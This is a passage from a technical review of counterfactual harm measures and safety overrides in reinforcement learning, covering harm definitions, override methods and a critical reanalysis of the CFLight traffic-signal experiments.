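E[max(0, G_agent − max(0, G_default))] = 0

To compute G_default, the program returns to a state the agent visited and runs the default policy with the same noise the agent encountered. Vaskov and colleagues could read this noise directly from the simulator in their experiments, so they did not need an encoder. They simulated four or five steps and used a learned estimate for the rest of the episode.

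In the last formula, the inner max(0, …) lets the agent keep a smaller margin than the default. If the default stops 3 m from an obstacle and the agent stops 1 m from it, neither violates the constraint, so the agent incurs no penalty. The outer max(0, …) prevents the agent from offsetting harm in one case with better results in another. If its violation is 4 m deeper than the default's in one case and 4 m shallower in another, the average difference is zero, but the formula gives an average harm of 2 m.

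The following example shows what each comparison can leave out. Half of all cars approach the junction fast and half slowly. The table gives the risk of a collision.

| | Fast approach | Slow approach | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Policy A | 0% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Policy B | 20%, never in the same circumstances as the default | 0% | 10% |
| Policy C | 10%, only in circumstances where the default also crashes | 0% | 5% |

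Policy A has a better average than the default, so it passes the loosest comparison, but it fails the state-by-state comparison because it endangers slow cars that the default would have kept safe. Policy B passes both comparisons of averages but fails the comparison in the same circumstances, because a fifth of its fast approaches end in a crash that the default would have avoided. Policy C passes all three comparisons.

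Some researchers use a risk measure that averages only the worst few per cent of cases. Vaskov and colleagues point out that this does not help, because a policy can still exchange one violation for another within those worst cases.

### Harm in the same circumstances

The strictest comparison builds on Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*. They define the harm of an action as the expected loss compared with a default action, given what actually happened:

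harm = E[max(0, U_default − U_actual)]

U measures how good the outcome is for the person affected. Benefit has the same formula as harm, with the two values swapped. The average improvement over the default always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

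| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

A program that compares only survival rates can't distinguish the treatments. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors prefer the first because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. Someone who cared only about their own chance of survival would have no reason to share that preference, so it rests on the moral view that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A no-harm constraint on a traffic signal rests on the same view. A city that only wants the fewest deaths should limit total risk instead.

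The strict version of the constraint, which requires exactly zero harm, is also very hard to satisfy. A policy with a 1% risk fails it, even if the default policy has a 20% risk, when that 1% falls in circumstances where the default is safe. In the experiments by Vaskov and colleagues, every trained policy still caused some harm. They note that the constraint can also apply to the probability of harm, and an engineer can then allow a small probability instead of zero. This probability, like any estimate of how often a switch does harm, depends on the causal model's assumptions.

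### Why a relative constraint can always be met

The default policy satisfies every relative constraint because it is never worse than itself, so an agent that includes the default among its candidates always has at least one that passes. When a crash is unavoidable, an agent whose default is full braking can still reject an action that would cause a worse crash than full braking.

This also matters during training. A common method maximises the reward minus w times the violation, and raises the weight w as long as violations continue. Suppose some starting states lead to an unavoidable violation that averages 0.5 m, and each update raises w by a tenth of the violation. After 15,000 updates, the number used in the rover experiments, w would be 750 and still rising. By then, the reward would have almost no influence on the policy.

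Researchers often avoid this by starting every training episode in a safe state, such as a vehicle standing still. Vaskov and colleagues object that the agent then rarely visits the edge of the viability kernel and may behave unsafely when it gets there. Relative constraints let them start half of the rover's episodes and 22% of the tractor-trailer's in states where the default policy could not avoid a violation.

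### What if the default is poor?

A relative constraint is only as strict as its default is safe. If the default is to brake in a straight line, and this hits a pedestrian whom the car could have avoided with a small swerve, an agent that does the same still satisfies the constraint.

Vaskov and colleagues' partial reply is that the constraint stops the agent from doing worse than the default but leaves it free to do better. Their trained tractor-trailer policies stayed safe in up to 9% of test starts where the default did not. But only the reward gives the agent a reason to improve on the default, which is another argument for keeping some collision penalty in Q. An engineer can also add an absolute limit that applies whenever at least one candidate meets it.

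Beckers and colleagues raise a more basic objection to comparing actions with a default action. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the default action can never cause harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the prescription counts as harmless, although the drug clearly injured the patient.

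Beckers and colleagues instead set a default level of well-being. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and an alternative would have caused a better outcome. The default depends on what people can reasonably expect, so not tipping a waiter leaves them below it in the United States but not in a country without tipping. At a junction, the default could be the safety of the city's present signal plan, or no collisions at all.

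Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm also handles cases where a second cause would have produced the same result. For example, a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. By a simple comparison, the heart attack did him no harm, because he would have died anyway. They avoid this conclusion by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. The same problem arises when a car hits a pedestrian just before another car would have. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a more general version of their own definition, which follows particular causal paths.

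The verdict can also depend on which candidate actions are considered. In the example of the stationary vehicle, the car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, who would have suffered worse injuries if it had done nothing. If those were the car's only options, then under Beckers and colleagues' definition it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob argues that he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had warned him. If he is right and a warning counts as a candidate action, the harm was strict. Applying the definition shows that the manufacturer and Bob disagree about which alternatives the car had, but it does not settle who is right.

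For a moving vehicle, Vaskov and colleagues consider a default policy more practical than a default level of well-being, because setting the level would require an engineer to work out what is achievable from each state. Richens and colleagues add that the definition based on a default level is hard to compute when there are many possible actions and outcomes, as with drug doses. Beckers and colleagues expect real cases to involve few enough variables for a program to check every possibility. Such a check may suit an investigation after an accident better than a controller that acts every half second.

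### Changing plan only when the gain outweighs the harm

The planner in *WhatIf* compares each new plan with the plan that the robot is already following. Yang and colleagues define the gain from switching as

A(ξ) = J(ξ, new plan) − J(ξ, current plan)

J is the total reward, and ξ is the physical situation, including friction and momentary disturbances. Unlike the ordinary advantage, this gain compares two particular plans under the same noise. In its basic form, the planner switches only if

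E[A(ξ)] > 0 and P(A(ξ) < −δ) ≤ ε

The first condition requires an average gain, and the second limits the probability that switching causes harm, defined as a loss of more than δ. Among the plans that qualify, the planner chooses the one with the largest average gain. It also subtracts a penalty when several learned models' predictions for a plan differ, so an uncertain plan needs a larger gain.

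The list is never empty, because keeping the current plan has a gain of zero and no probability of harm. But if the current plan is dangerous, the rule can block a switch to a safer one. Suppose the current plan is the permitted phase, with a 20% collision risk, and the alternative is the protected phase, with a 1% risk and 10 more units of waiting. If a collision counts as a loss of 500 units, switching gains 85 units on average. In about 80% of situations, however, the permitted phase would have caused no collision, and switching only adds waiting. With δ at 5, each of these cases counts as harm, so the planner does not switch at any sensible ε. With δ at 50, only new collisions count as harm. Their probability is at most 1%, so the planner switches if ε is 5%.

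An engineer who uses this rule for safety should therefore set δ above the ordinary cost of caution, or measure harm by collisions alone.

Yang and colleagues' design also has a separate safety screen. If the planner simulates an action in hindsight and finds that it would have caused a collision, it adds that action to the screen for later decisions. Their paper describes planned experiments but reports no results. They plan to measure the share of harmful switches in a simulator and compare it with ε. They also plan to test the planner without the harm limit, which would show how much the limit contributes.

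### A penalty in place of a limit

Instead of rejecting risky candidates, a program can subtract a penalty for risk and take the highest score:

score = Q(s,a) − β × risk

In the example with four phases, the choice depends on β as follows.

| β | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | Permitted |
| 5 to 24 | Shortened permitted |
| 24 to 325 | Protected |
| Above 325 | All red |

With a penalty, the agent always has an action to choose, so it never faces an empty list. But a large enough gain in efficiency can outweigh any risk. With β at 20, the agent normally chooses the shortened phase. If heavy traffic raised the Q of the permitted phase from 11.5 to 16 and left the others unchanged, the permitted phase would score 12 and the agent would choose it despite a 20% risk of collision. A 10% limit on risk would rule out the permitted phase however heavy the traffic became.

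Richens and colleagues apply the penalty to harm instead of risk, using U − λ × harm. An agent with a λ of 2, for example, accepts one more unit of harm only if the action also brings at least three more units of benefit. They tested this on a model of the drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and a λ of 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, a dose with 2% less effect caused 90% less harm.

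A penalty on harm also differs from a penalty on variability. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an uncertain return, and an AI assistant finds a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that penalises variability never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. With a large enough penalty, the assistant cancels her investment, because it treats market fluctuations as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return.

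Richens and colleagues prove that this problem arises for almost any objective that depends only on the action and its outcome. Some change in the environment will make an agent with such an objective choose needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would do at least as well on average with less harm. They do not show that such a change is likely.

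### Learning a policy from outcomes adjusted for harm

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the penalty to a whole sequence of decisions. The paper's example has four patients who each need treatment twice. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

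The method first estimates the harm rate of each recorded action, which is the probability that a reference action would have given a better immediate outcome. It subtracts β times this rate from the recorded outcome. It then learns a policy from the adjusted data by fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly estimates Q from the latest reward plus the best estimated value of the next state. Because the adjustment comes before the learning, engineers can also use it with other algorithms.

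The harm rate requires an assumption about how a person's outcomes under two actions are related. If both follow bell curves, the formula is

harm rate = Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, and r′ and σ′ are those under the reference action. The correlation ρ is positive when people who do well under one action also tend to do well under the other. As with the two signal phases, the data do not determine how the two outcomes are related. Suppose the chosen action is better by 1 unit on average and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is then 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if it is 0.5, 13% if it is 0.9 and zero if it is 1. Li, Wu and Shi therefore recommend repeating the analysis with several values of ρ.

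Each β provably corresponds to a limit on total harm: the policy that is best under the penalty is also the best among policies that cause no more total harm than it does. However, the engineer learns this limit only after training. The limit also applies to the total over all people and times, so the policy can still impose a high probability of harm on one person in one state.

In a simulation with 1,000 people and 20 decisions each, a small penalty worked well but a large one was wasteful. The table gives the total discounted outcome and the average size of the harm.

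| Policy | Outcome | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| Random actions | 1.548 | 0.134 |

The smallest penalty reduced harm by 44% and the outcome by less than 2%. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 did not reduce harm further, and it left the outcome well below that of random actions. An engineer should therefore try a range of penalties and stop raising β when harm no longer falls.

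Li, Wu and Shi also applied the method to 8,916 synthetic patient records that imitate HIV treatment over 60 months, with four drug combinations. Without a penalty, the learned policy had an estimated outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With β between 3 and 7 and ρ between 0 and 1, the harm rate fell by 51% to 76%, to between 6.5% and 13.0%, while the outcome fell by 6% to 19%, to between 4.901 and 5.701. The treatments in the records did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 38.3%.

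These harm rates are estimates from the same formula that the method uses for training, so an error in the formula would affect both the policy and its evaluation. The paper also reports the same harm rate for the unpenalized policy at all three values of ρ, although the rate given by the formula generally depends on ρ. The reductions in harm at different values of ρ may therefore not be comparable.

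## Overriding the action or retraining the policy

Once the program has selected a safer action, it can override the policy by sending that action to the signal or the car instead of the policy's own. It can also retrain the policy on the simulated outcomes so that the policy proposes better actions in future.

An override works the first time a danger appears, but only if the simulation finishes in time. Retraining has no such deadline, and the policy may apply what it learns to similar states that nobody simulated. But retraining comes too late for the decision that prompted it, and the retrained policy can still choose a dangerous action.

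Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous phase 100 times in 10,000 decisions. An override that catches 95% of these lets five through, and retraining that removes 90% leaves ten. Using both would leave one dangerous phase per 20,000 decisions if their errors were independent. In practice, both usually rely on the same causal model, so they share some errors.

### How CFLight trains its policy

CFLight only retrains. The pseudocode by Li and colleagues has four steps.

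1. The agent sometimes picks a phase at random to explore. Otherwise it takes the phase with the highest Q-value.
2. The traffic simulator runs that phase, and the program stores the result in a replay buffer, a collection of past experience.
3. After a warm-up period, the program draws samples from this buffer and from a second buffer of simulated alternatives, and uses them to update the Q-network.
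4. Every 50 rounds, the program empties the second buffer and updates the causal model. If there was a collision, it refills the buffer with the predicted results of other phases.

The causal model therefore affects the signal only through later changes to the Q-network. An engineer could add an override between steps 1 and 2 by simulating the ten phases. The override would also screen the random phases, which matters on a real road because the agent picks them without regard to traffic.

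Over 800 rounds of training, step 4 happens 16 times. Emptying the buffer removes predictions from older versions of the causal model. But if no new collisions occur, the buffer stays empty, and a policy that has become safe trains on fewer and fewer examples of danger. An engineer could keep some of the old pre-collision states and simulate them again with the updated model.

### Reward, loss or Q-value

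CFLight-R trains on the difference between two rewards:

CF_r = r_cf − r_ac

Here r_cf is the simulated reward for another phase, and r_ac is the recorded reward for the phase that led to the collision. In Li and colleagues' example, waiting time stays the same and collisions fall from two to none, so CF_r is 0 − (−2) = +2. The example leaves out CFLight's weight of 0.5 on collisions, which would make the result +1. For simulated transitions, CF_r takes the place of the reward R in the standard Q-learning update:

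Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The learning rate α controls the size of each update, and the maximum is over the next actions a′.

This puts real and simulated rewards on different scales. A protected phase with no collisions and no waiting earns 0 in the real data but +2 in the simulated data. The agent may then value a state just before a possible crash more highly than a safe state, because only the first offers a bonus. Training on r_cf itself would avoid this.

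CFLight-Loss adds a term to the loss that the Q-network minimises. In simplified notation, the loss is

J = 0.5 × (squared error in Q) + 0.5 × D_KL(P ‖ P_θ)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P / P_θ), which measures how far one distribution is from another. P comes from a separate component that assesses which actions are unsafe, and P_θ comes from the network's advantages. For simulated data, P_θ uses the safe phase with the highest advantage. If P assigns probabilities of 10% to the permitted phase and 90% to the protected one, while the network assigns 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.55. It falls to 0.04 if the network's probabilities change to 20% and 80%.

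Minimising this term pulls the network towards P, so P has to favour safe phases. But Li and colleagues call P the "unsafe advantage distribution". If that name is literal, the term would train the agent to prefer the phases that caused collisions. Anyone who rebuilds CFLight-Loss should check in the code which phases P favours.

In CFLight-Q's weighted sum, the third Q-value comes from CF_r:

Q = 0.5 N(Q_eff) + 0.5 N(Q_safe) + 0.5 N(Q_cf), where N(x) = (x − min) / (max − min)

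Li and colleagues don't say whether they take the minimum and maximum over the phases in one state or over all the data. If they take them over one state with two phases, the better phase always scores 1 and the worse one 0, however small the difference. The protected phase would then beat the permitted one by 1.0 to 0.5 whenever both safety values were better for it, even if it prevented only one collision in a million.

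### What the convergence lemma covers

Li and colleagues support their training method with a lemma from Lu and colleagues. Given the transition dynamics, Q-learning on the augmented data converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the learning rates satisfy

Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞

The first condition lets the updates correct any starting error, and the second makes random fluctuations die away. A rate of 1/t satisfies both, but the constant rates in CFLight's settings violate the second.

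The proof builds on the earlier rank argument. Lu and colleagues conclude that simulated transitions follow the same decision process as real ones, so the usual convergence proof for Q-learning applies.

Li and colleagues argue that the number of states is finite because they sort the traffic readings into bins. But the usual proof that Q-learning converges applies to a table with a separate value for each state and action, and it requires every entry to be updated indefinitely. CFLight's grid has far too many possible states for a table, so it uses a neural network. Because all states share the network's weights, an update for one state can make the values of others less accurate. Q-learning with a neural network can therefore fail to converge even when the number of states is finite.

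The lemma also assumes the true dynamics are known, while CFLight learns them from data. Even if training converged, the policy would be best for the modelled junction but not necessarily for the real one.

Simulating alternatives only after collisions can introduce another error. In the two-car example, under fresh noise, keeping speed causes a collision 31% of the time and braking causes one 2% of the time. Among the noise values that cause a collision when the agent keeps its speed, braking also causes one 7% of the time. Training a policy only on noise inferred from collisions would therefore make braking seem about three times as dangerous as it is. Using fresh noise or replaying safe episodes along with the collisions avoids this bias.

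### Failures that another action would have avoided

To separate bad choices from bad luck, Yang and colleagues calculate the regret after each attempt:

R = max over plans a of E[J(ξ, a) − J(ξ, a_F)]

J is again the total reward in the physical situation ξ, here inferred from the attempt, and a_F is the plan the robot carried out. R is 0 if no other plan would have done better, and it is never negative because a_F is itself one of the plans.

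R can be positive even if another plan would only have made the collision slightly less severe, so a positive R does not prove that the failure was avoidable. To find out which collisions were avoidable, engineers should calculate R from collisions alone.

Besides updating its friction estimate and its safety screen, the planner starts the next attempt from the plan that would have worked best. It also trains a network that suggests plans, giving each simulated plan the weight

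exp(A / η)

A is the plan's average gain over the one the robot carried out, and η controls how strongly the training favours better plans. When η is 10, a plan that gains 10 units gets a weight of 2.7, an equal plan gets 1, and a plan that loses 10 units gets 0.37. The planner still simulates the suggested plans before acting, so this design combines retraining with a check in advance.

Hindsight can also penalise a good decision. Suppose an agent shows the protected phase, which has a 1% collision risk, instead of the permitted phase, which has a 20% risk. If a rear-end collision follows, the regret may be positive because the permitted phase would have avoided that crash. Training on this case alone would push the policy towards the more dangerous phase. Training on every episode, including the many in which the protected phase went well, corrects for this.

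### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare three kinds of override.

- **Replacement** executes the proposed action if it is safe and otherwise substitutes another. The substitute can be a random safe action or the output of a fixed backup controller.
- **Projection** substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. If steering angles above 12 degrees are unsafe, a proposed angle of 20 degrees becomes 12. Signal phases have no obvious distance between them, so projection does not suit them.
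- **Masking** removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If a policy gives four phases probabilities of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and the first is unsafe, the other three rise to 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%.

Overriding with the safe candidate that has the highest advantage is a form of replacement.

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. The agents with overrides never broke the safety limits, while those without overrides still broke them after training had converged. On the drone task, replacement gave the highest average reward and intervened least often.

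Projection often leaves the system at the edge of the safe region, where fewer safe actions remain at the next step. Small numerical errors can also make the search for the closest safe action fail. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a suitable controller. Masking works well with discrete actions but is hard to apply to continuous ones.

These results depended on a safety check that used known equations and bounded disturbances, not a learned causal model. The tests replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones or with a backup controller's actions, so they do not show whether choosing the replacement by advantage works better.

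### What to record after an override

After an override, the agent has proposed one action and executed another, so the program needs a rule for which to store. Suppose the agent proposes the permitted phase, the program shows the protected phase instead, and the reward is −30. Krasowski and colleagues compare four kinds of record, shown here with an invented penalty of 20.

| Method | What the program stores |
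|---|---|
| Proposed action | Permitted, −30 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | Permitted, −50 |
| Executed action | Protected, −30 |
| Both | Permitted, −50, and protected, −30 |

With the first method, the agent learns that proposing either phase leads to the same result, so it has no reason to stop proposing the dangerous one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem "action aliasing". Recording only the executed action gives the right reward for the protected phase but gives the agent no evidence about the permitted phase.

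In the drone test, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. Agents trained with the penalty received more reward than the average agent without an override. Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, possibly because a replacement can differ greatly from anything the policy would have chosen. The harm was most noticeable with PPO, which assumes its training data come from the current policy. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and storing the executed action only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's choices.

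The penalty can be a constant or can grow with the size of the correction. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that a constant does not reflect how unsafe the proposed action was. It also warns that a penalty neither enforces safety during training nor maximises the true reward.

False alarms make this worse. In the earlier detector example, 84% of the flags were false, so a program that overrode and penalised the agent at every flag would mostly punish safe actions. For signal phases, an engineer could instead base the penalty on the difference in predicted risk between the proposed and executed phases. A false alarm would then lead to only a small penalty, provided that the causal model correctly predicted a low risk for the proposed phase.

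The causal model must train on the executed action, whatever the policy trains on. Suppose the agent proposes the permitted phase 100 times in a state where that phase has a 20% collision risk, and the program replaces it 90 times with a protected phase that has a 1% risk. On average, 2.9 collisions will occur. If the log recorded the proposed actions instead of the executed ones, the permitted phase would appear to have a 2.9% risk, and the program might stop overriding it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by storing the proposed action for training the policy and the executed action for training the model.

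*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both the proposed and the executed action in the same update. The Q-network learns from the executed action, while the policy is penalized for unsafe proposals. To estimate future rewards, the program also passes the policy's next proposal through the safety filter, so the Q-values account for later overrides, unlike ordinary Q-values.

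The effect of overriding actions also depends on the learning algorithm. According to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Q-learning ignores changes to an agent's actions, while a related algorithm called Sarsa takes them into account. This is because Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best action at the next step, whereas Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next. CFLight uses a form of Q-learning, so an agent built on it could keep making plans that rely on phases an override would block. A policy can also come to depend on its overrides.

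### Driving models that revise their own plans

Some driving systems check a plan before executing it but don't use a separate causal model to do so. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe one such model in *Counterfactual VLA*. It takes in camera video and writes a plan for the next 6.4 seconds, such as accelerating and keeping its lane. It can then write out what would happen under that plan, revise the plan, and produce the path for the car to follow.

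To create training examples, the researchers looked for scenes where the model's path was poor but improved when they supplied the correct plan. They then used a larger model to generate explanations of what was wrong with the original plan. During training, they excluded the original plan from the loss so that the model would not learn to repeat the mistake.

From these results, readers can separate the effect of retraining from that of revising the plan. The table shows how far the predicted paths were from the human driver's path, for the best of six predictions and for the average of all six. Lower values are better.

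| Version | Best of six | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| Retrained on the difficult scenes, without written reasoning | 0.791 | 1.504 |
| Full training, revision switched off | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| Full training, revision in 15% of cases | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Full training, revision every time | 0.932 | 2.114 |

About two thirds of the improvement in the best prediction came from retraining on difficult scenes. Revising the plan added the rest but made the average prediction worse, which matters because a car can follow only one path. Revising every plan made both the best and the average prediction worse than the original model's, so such a system needs a reliable way to identify which plans to revise.

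In Peng and colleagues' tests, 2.24% of the original model's predicted paths hit another road user within five seconds, compared with 1.91% for the fully trained model. The tests used recorded traffic, so other drivers could not react to the car.

In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) question whether written reasoning of this kind reflects cause and effect. They trained five models on accident videos, with and without counterfactual explanations. In most of the models, the explanations shifted decisions towards stopping or slowing down. One model's accuracy rose from 22% to 46% in cases that required stopping, but fell from 59% to 45% in cases where keeping its speed was right. Hiding the object that caused an accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one.

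The written plan and the driven path can also disagree. When researchers removed objects from scenes in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), the models stopped mentioning them, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new reasoning. A safety screen should therefore test the final path, not the written plan.

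### How much time an override has

Li and colleagues report that CFLight's causal model takes 0.27 seconds to generate one sample, which they consider fast enough for real-time use. It generates 2,000 samples in 0.79 seconds and 8,000 in 2.32 seconds, so each batch appears to take a fixed 0.2 to 0.3 seconds plus about a quarter of a millisecond per sample. Testing ten phases once each in one batch would therefore take about as long as testing one.

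A signal phase usually lasts at least several seconds, so a controller has time to run thousands of simulations before the next change. It can start them during the current phase if it predicts where the cars will be when the next phase begins.

A car has much less time. At 15 metres per second, it travels 4 metres in 0.27 seconds and 12 metres in the 0.79 seconds that 2,000 simulations take. In the earlier braking example, the car needed only 11.5 metres to stop on a high-friction road. The rover in Vaskov and colleagues' experiments made a decision every half second, which is enough time for roughly 1,000 samples and nothing else.

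Written reasoning can take even longer. Peng and colleagues' model produced an average of 113 tokens (short pieces of text) per decision when it revised selectively, and 257 when it revised every time. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, generating them would take about 1.1 and 2.6 seconds, respectively.

CFLight's times were measured on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor, and a roadside cabinet or a car may have slower hardware. The times also exclude reading the sensors, flagging the state and comparing the candidates. An engineer should measure the whole sequence on the hardware that will run it and plan for the slowest cases, not the average.

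The program also needs a rule for when time runs out. It can prepare the default action first and execute it at the deadline unless the simulation has found a better one. A fixed backup controller suits this role because, as Krasowski and colleagues note, its computing time does not increase with the number of possible actions, whereas the time needed to check every action for a mask increases in proportion to that number.

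## Measuring what safety costs in efficiency

A traffic signal can prevent nearly every collision by keeping most cars waiting, so a drop in collisions is hard to judge without knowing how delay changed. CFLight's tests measured both collisions and delay.

### CFLight's simulated junctions

Li and colleagues tested CFLight in SUMO, a program that simulates every car separately. They used an invented junction with four approaches and a model of a real junction in Cologne with eight approach lanes and recorded traffic patterns. They trained each method for 800 rounds and averaged the results over the last ten. They measured the number of collisions, the number of cars that got through (throughput) and the average time a car waited (delay).

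SUMO's drivers normally avoid each other, so the researchers made them careless. SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* defines the setting they used as the probability that a driver ignores vehicles already in the junction, drawn again at every time step. The researchers set it to 40% but describe it as a collision rate. With half-second steps, a driver who faces a conflicting car for two seconds has an 87% chance of ignoring it at least once and a 2.6% chance of ignoring it the whole time.

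*SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2022), the method that CFLight-Loss extends, used the same kind of stress test because it quickly produces many collisions. The counts do not translate into accident rates on a real road, and the setting may affect which method looks best. Suppose one type of collision requires a driver to ignore another car for four steps in a row, and another requires only one such step. Lowering the probability of ignoring a car at each step from 0.4 to 0.1 makes the first type 256 times rarer but the second only four times rarer. An engineer should therefore repeat the comparison at several settings.

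The results also depend on how the simulator defines and handles collisions. According to SUMO's *Safety* page, the simulator can count two cars on the same road as having collided when the gap between them is too small, even if they don't touch. Under CFLight's settings, the limit is 1 metre. After a collision, the cars stop for one second, and SUMO then moves the car behind to the next road on its route. A real crash can block a junction for an hour, so the simulated delays leave out most of the time that preventing a crash would save.

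### The 93.1% reduction

CFLight's best-known result comes from the synthetic junction. The table lists each CFLight variant after its closest counterpart without counterfactual training. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Method | Treatment of safety | Collisions | Average delay | Cars through | Collisions per 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DQN | None | 19.0 | 4.24 s | 1,786 | 10.6 |
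| Syn-R | Collision penalty in the reward | 3.5 | 9.25 s | 1,785 | 2.0 |
| CFLight-R | Same, plus counterfactual part | 2.5 | 8.67 s | 1,803 | 1.4 |
| Syn-Q | Separate Q-value for safety | 5.7 | 8.54 s | 1,753 | 3.3 |
| CFLight-Q | Same, plus counterfactual part | 4.6 | 8.87 s | 1,781 | 2.6 |
| SafeLight-Loss | Safety term in the loss | 1.8 | 30.29 s | 1,106 | 1.6 |
| CFLight-Loss | Same, plus counterfactual part | 1.3 | 29.89 s | 1,107 | 1.2 |
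| Fixed timing | Preset phases | 7.6 | 31.22 s | 1,782 | 4.3 |

CFLight-Loss had 93.1% fewer collisions than 3DQN, a standard learner trained only to shorten waits, but delay rose sevenfold and throughput fell by 38%. Li and colleagues conclude that CFLight reduced collisions by this much while improving traffic efficiency, but their results contradict the claim about efficiency. Some of the reduction in collisions came from letting fewer cars through, and collisions per car fell by 89%.

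Most of the reduction in collisions came from the ordinary safety term. SafeLight-Loss, which has no counterfactual part, cut collisions by 90.5%. The counterfactual part accounts for 0.5 of the 17.7 collisions that CFLight-Loss avoided per round.

Even that difference may be due to chance. Averages of 1.8 and 1.3 over ten rounds amount to 18 and 13 collisions. If both methods had the same true collision rate and collisions were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 47% of the time. The published margins of ±0.15 and ±0.16 suggest much more precision, but Li and colleagues don't explain what the margins represent. They can't be standard deviations between rounds, because collision counts are whole numbers, and whole numbers that average 1.8 have a standard deviation of at least 0.4. Li and colleagues also don't state how many times they trained each method, and training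 the same method twice can produce policies that differ in safety.

CFLight-R offers a better balance between safety and efficiency. It had only slightly more collisions per car than CFLight-Loss, with less than a third of the delay, and it did better than Syn-R on both measures. It had 25 collisions over ten rounds, compared with 35 for Syn-R, but chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Together, the three CFLight variants had 84 collisions, compared with 110 for their counterparts. Chance would produce that gap about 7% of the time, so the synthetic results are weak evidence that the counterfactual part helps.

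Li and colleagues' main comparison also omits SafeLight-R, the version of SafeLight that puts the safety term in the reward. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, SafeLight-R had no collisions in ten runs and an average delay of 16.6 seconds. Another version, SafeLight-Act, uses rules from a traffic engineering manual to override unsafe left turns. It cut collisions by 94% on Du and colleagues' synthetic junction but by only 16% in Li and colleagues' test. This might be because the controller in Du and colleagues' test adjusted the length of phases in a fixed cycle, while the one in Li and colleagues' test chose phases freely. But SafeLight-Act also did well, averaging 0.2 collisions, when Du and colleagues let a different learner choose phases freely. Before crediting a new method with an improvement, an engineer should check that the older method performs about as well as it did in its original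 tests.

### The Cologne junction

The counterfactual part made a much larger difference in Cologne, at least for CFLight-R.

| Method | Collisions | Average delay | Cars through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DQN | 40.1 | 5.54 s | 2,014 |
| Syn-R | 20.3 | 12.59 s | 2,014 |
| CFLight-R | 5.3 | 20.27 s | 2,014 |
| Syn-Q | 13.1 | 16.20 s | 2,014 |
| CFLight-Q | 9.9 | 22.28 s | 2,015 |
| SafeLight-Loss | 13.4 | 66.86 s | 1,734 |
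| CFLight-Loss | 13.3 | 47.74 s | 2,015 |
| Fixed timing | 35.1 | 67.25 s | 2,015 |

CFLight-R had 74% fewer collisions than Syn-R but 61% more delay. CFLight-Q had 24% fewer collisions than Syn-Q but 38% more delay. CFLight-Loss had almost the same number of collisions as SafeLight-Loss, with 29% less delay and 16% more cars getting through.

Li and colleagues summarise these results as an average reduction in collisions of 32.6%, which is the unweighted mean of their reductions of 73.8%, 24.1% and 0.01%. They also list CFLight-Loss's improvement in delay as 40%, because they divide the saving by the new delay instead of the old one.

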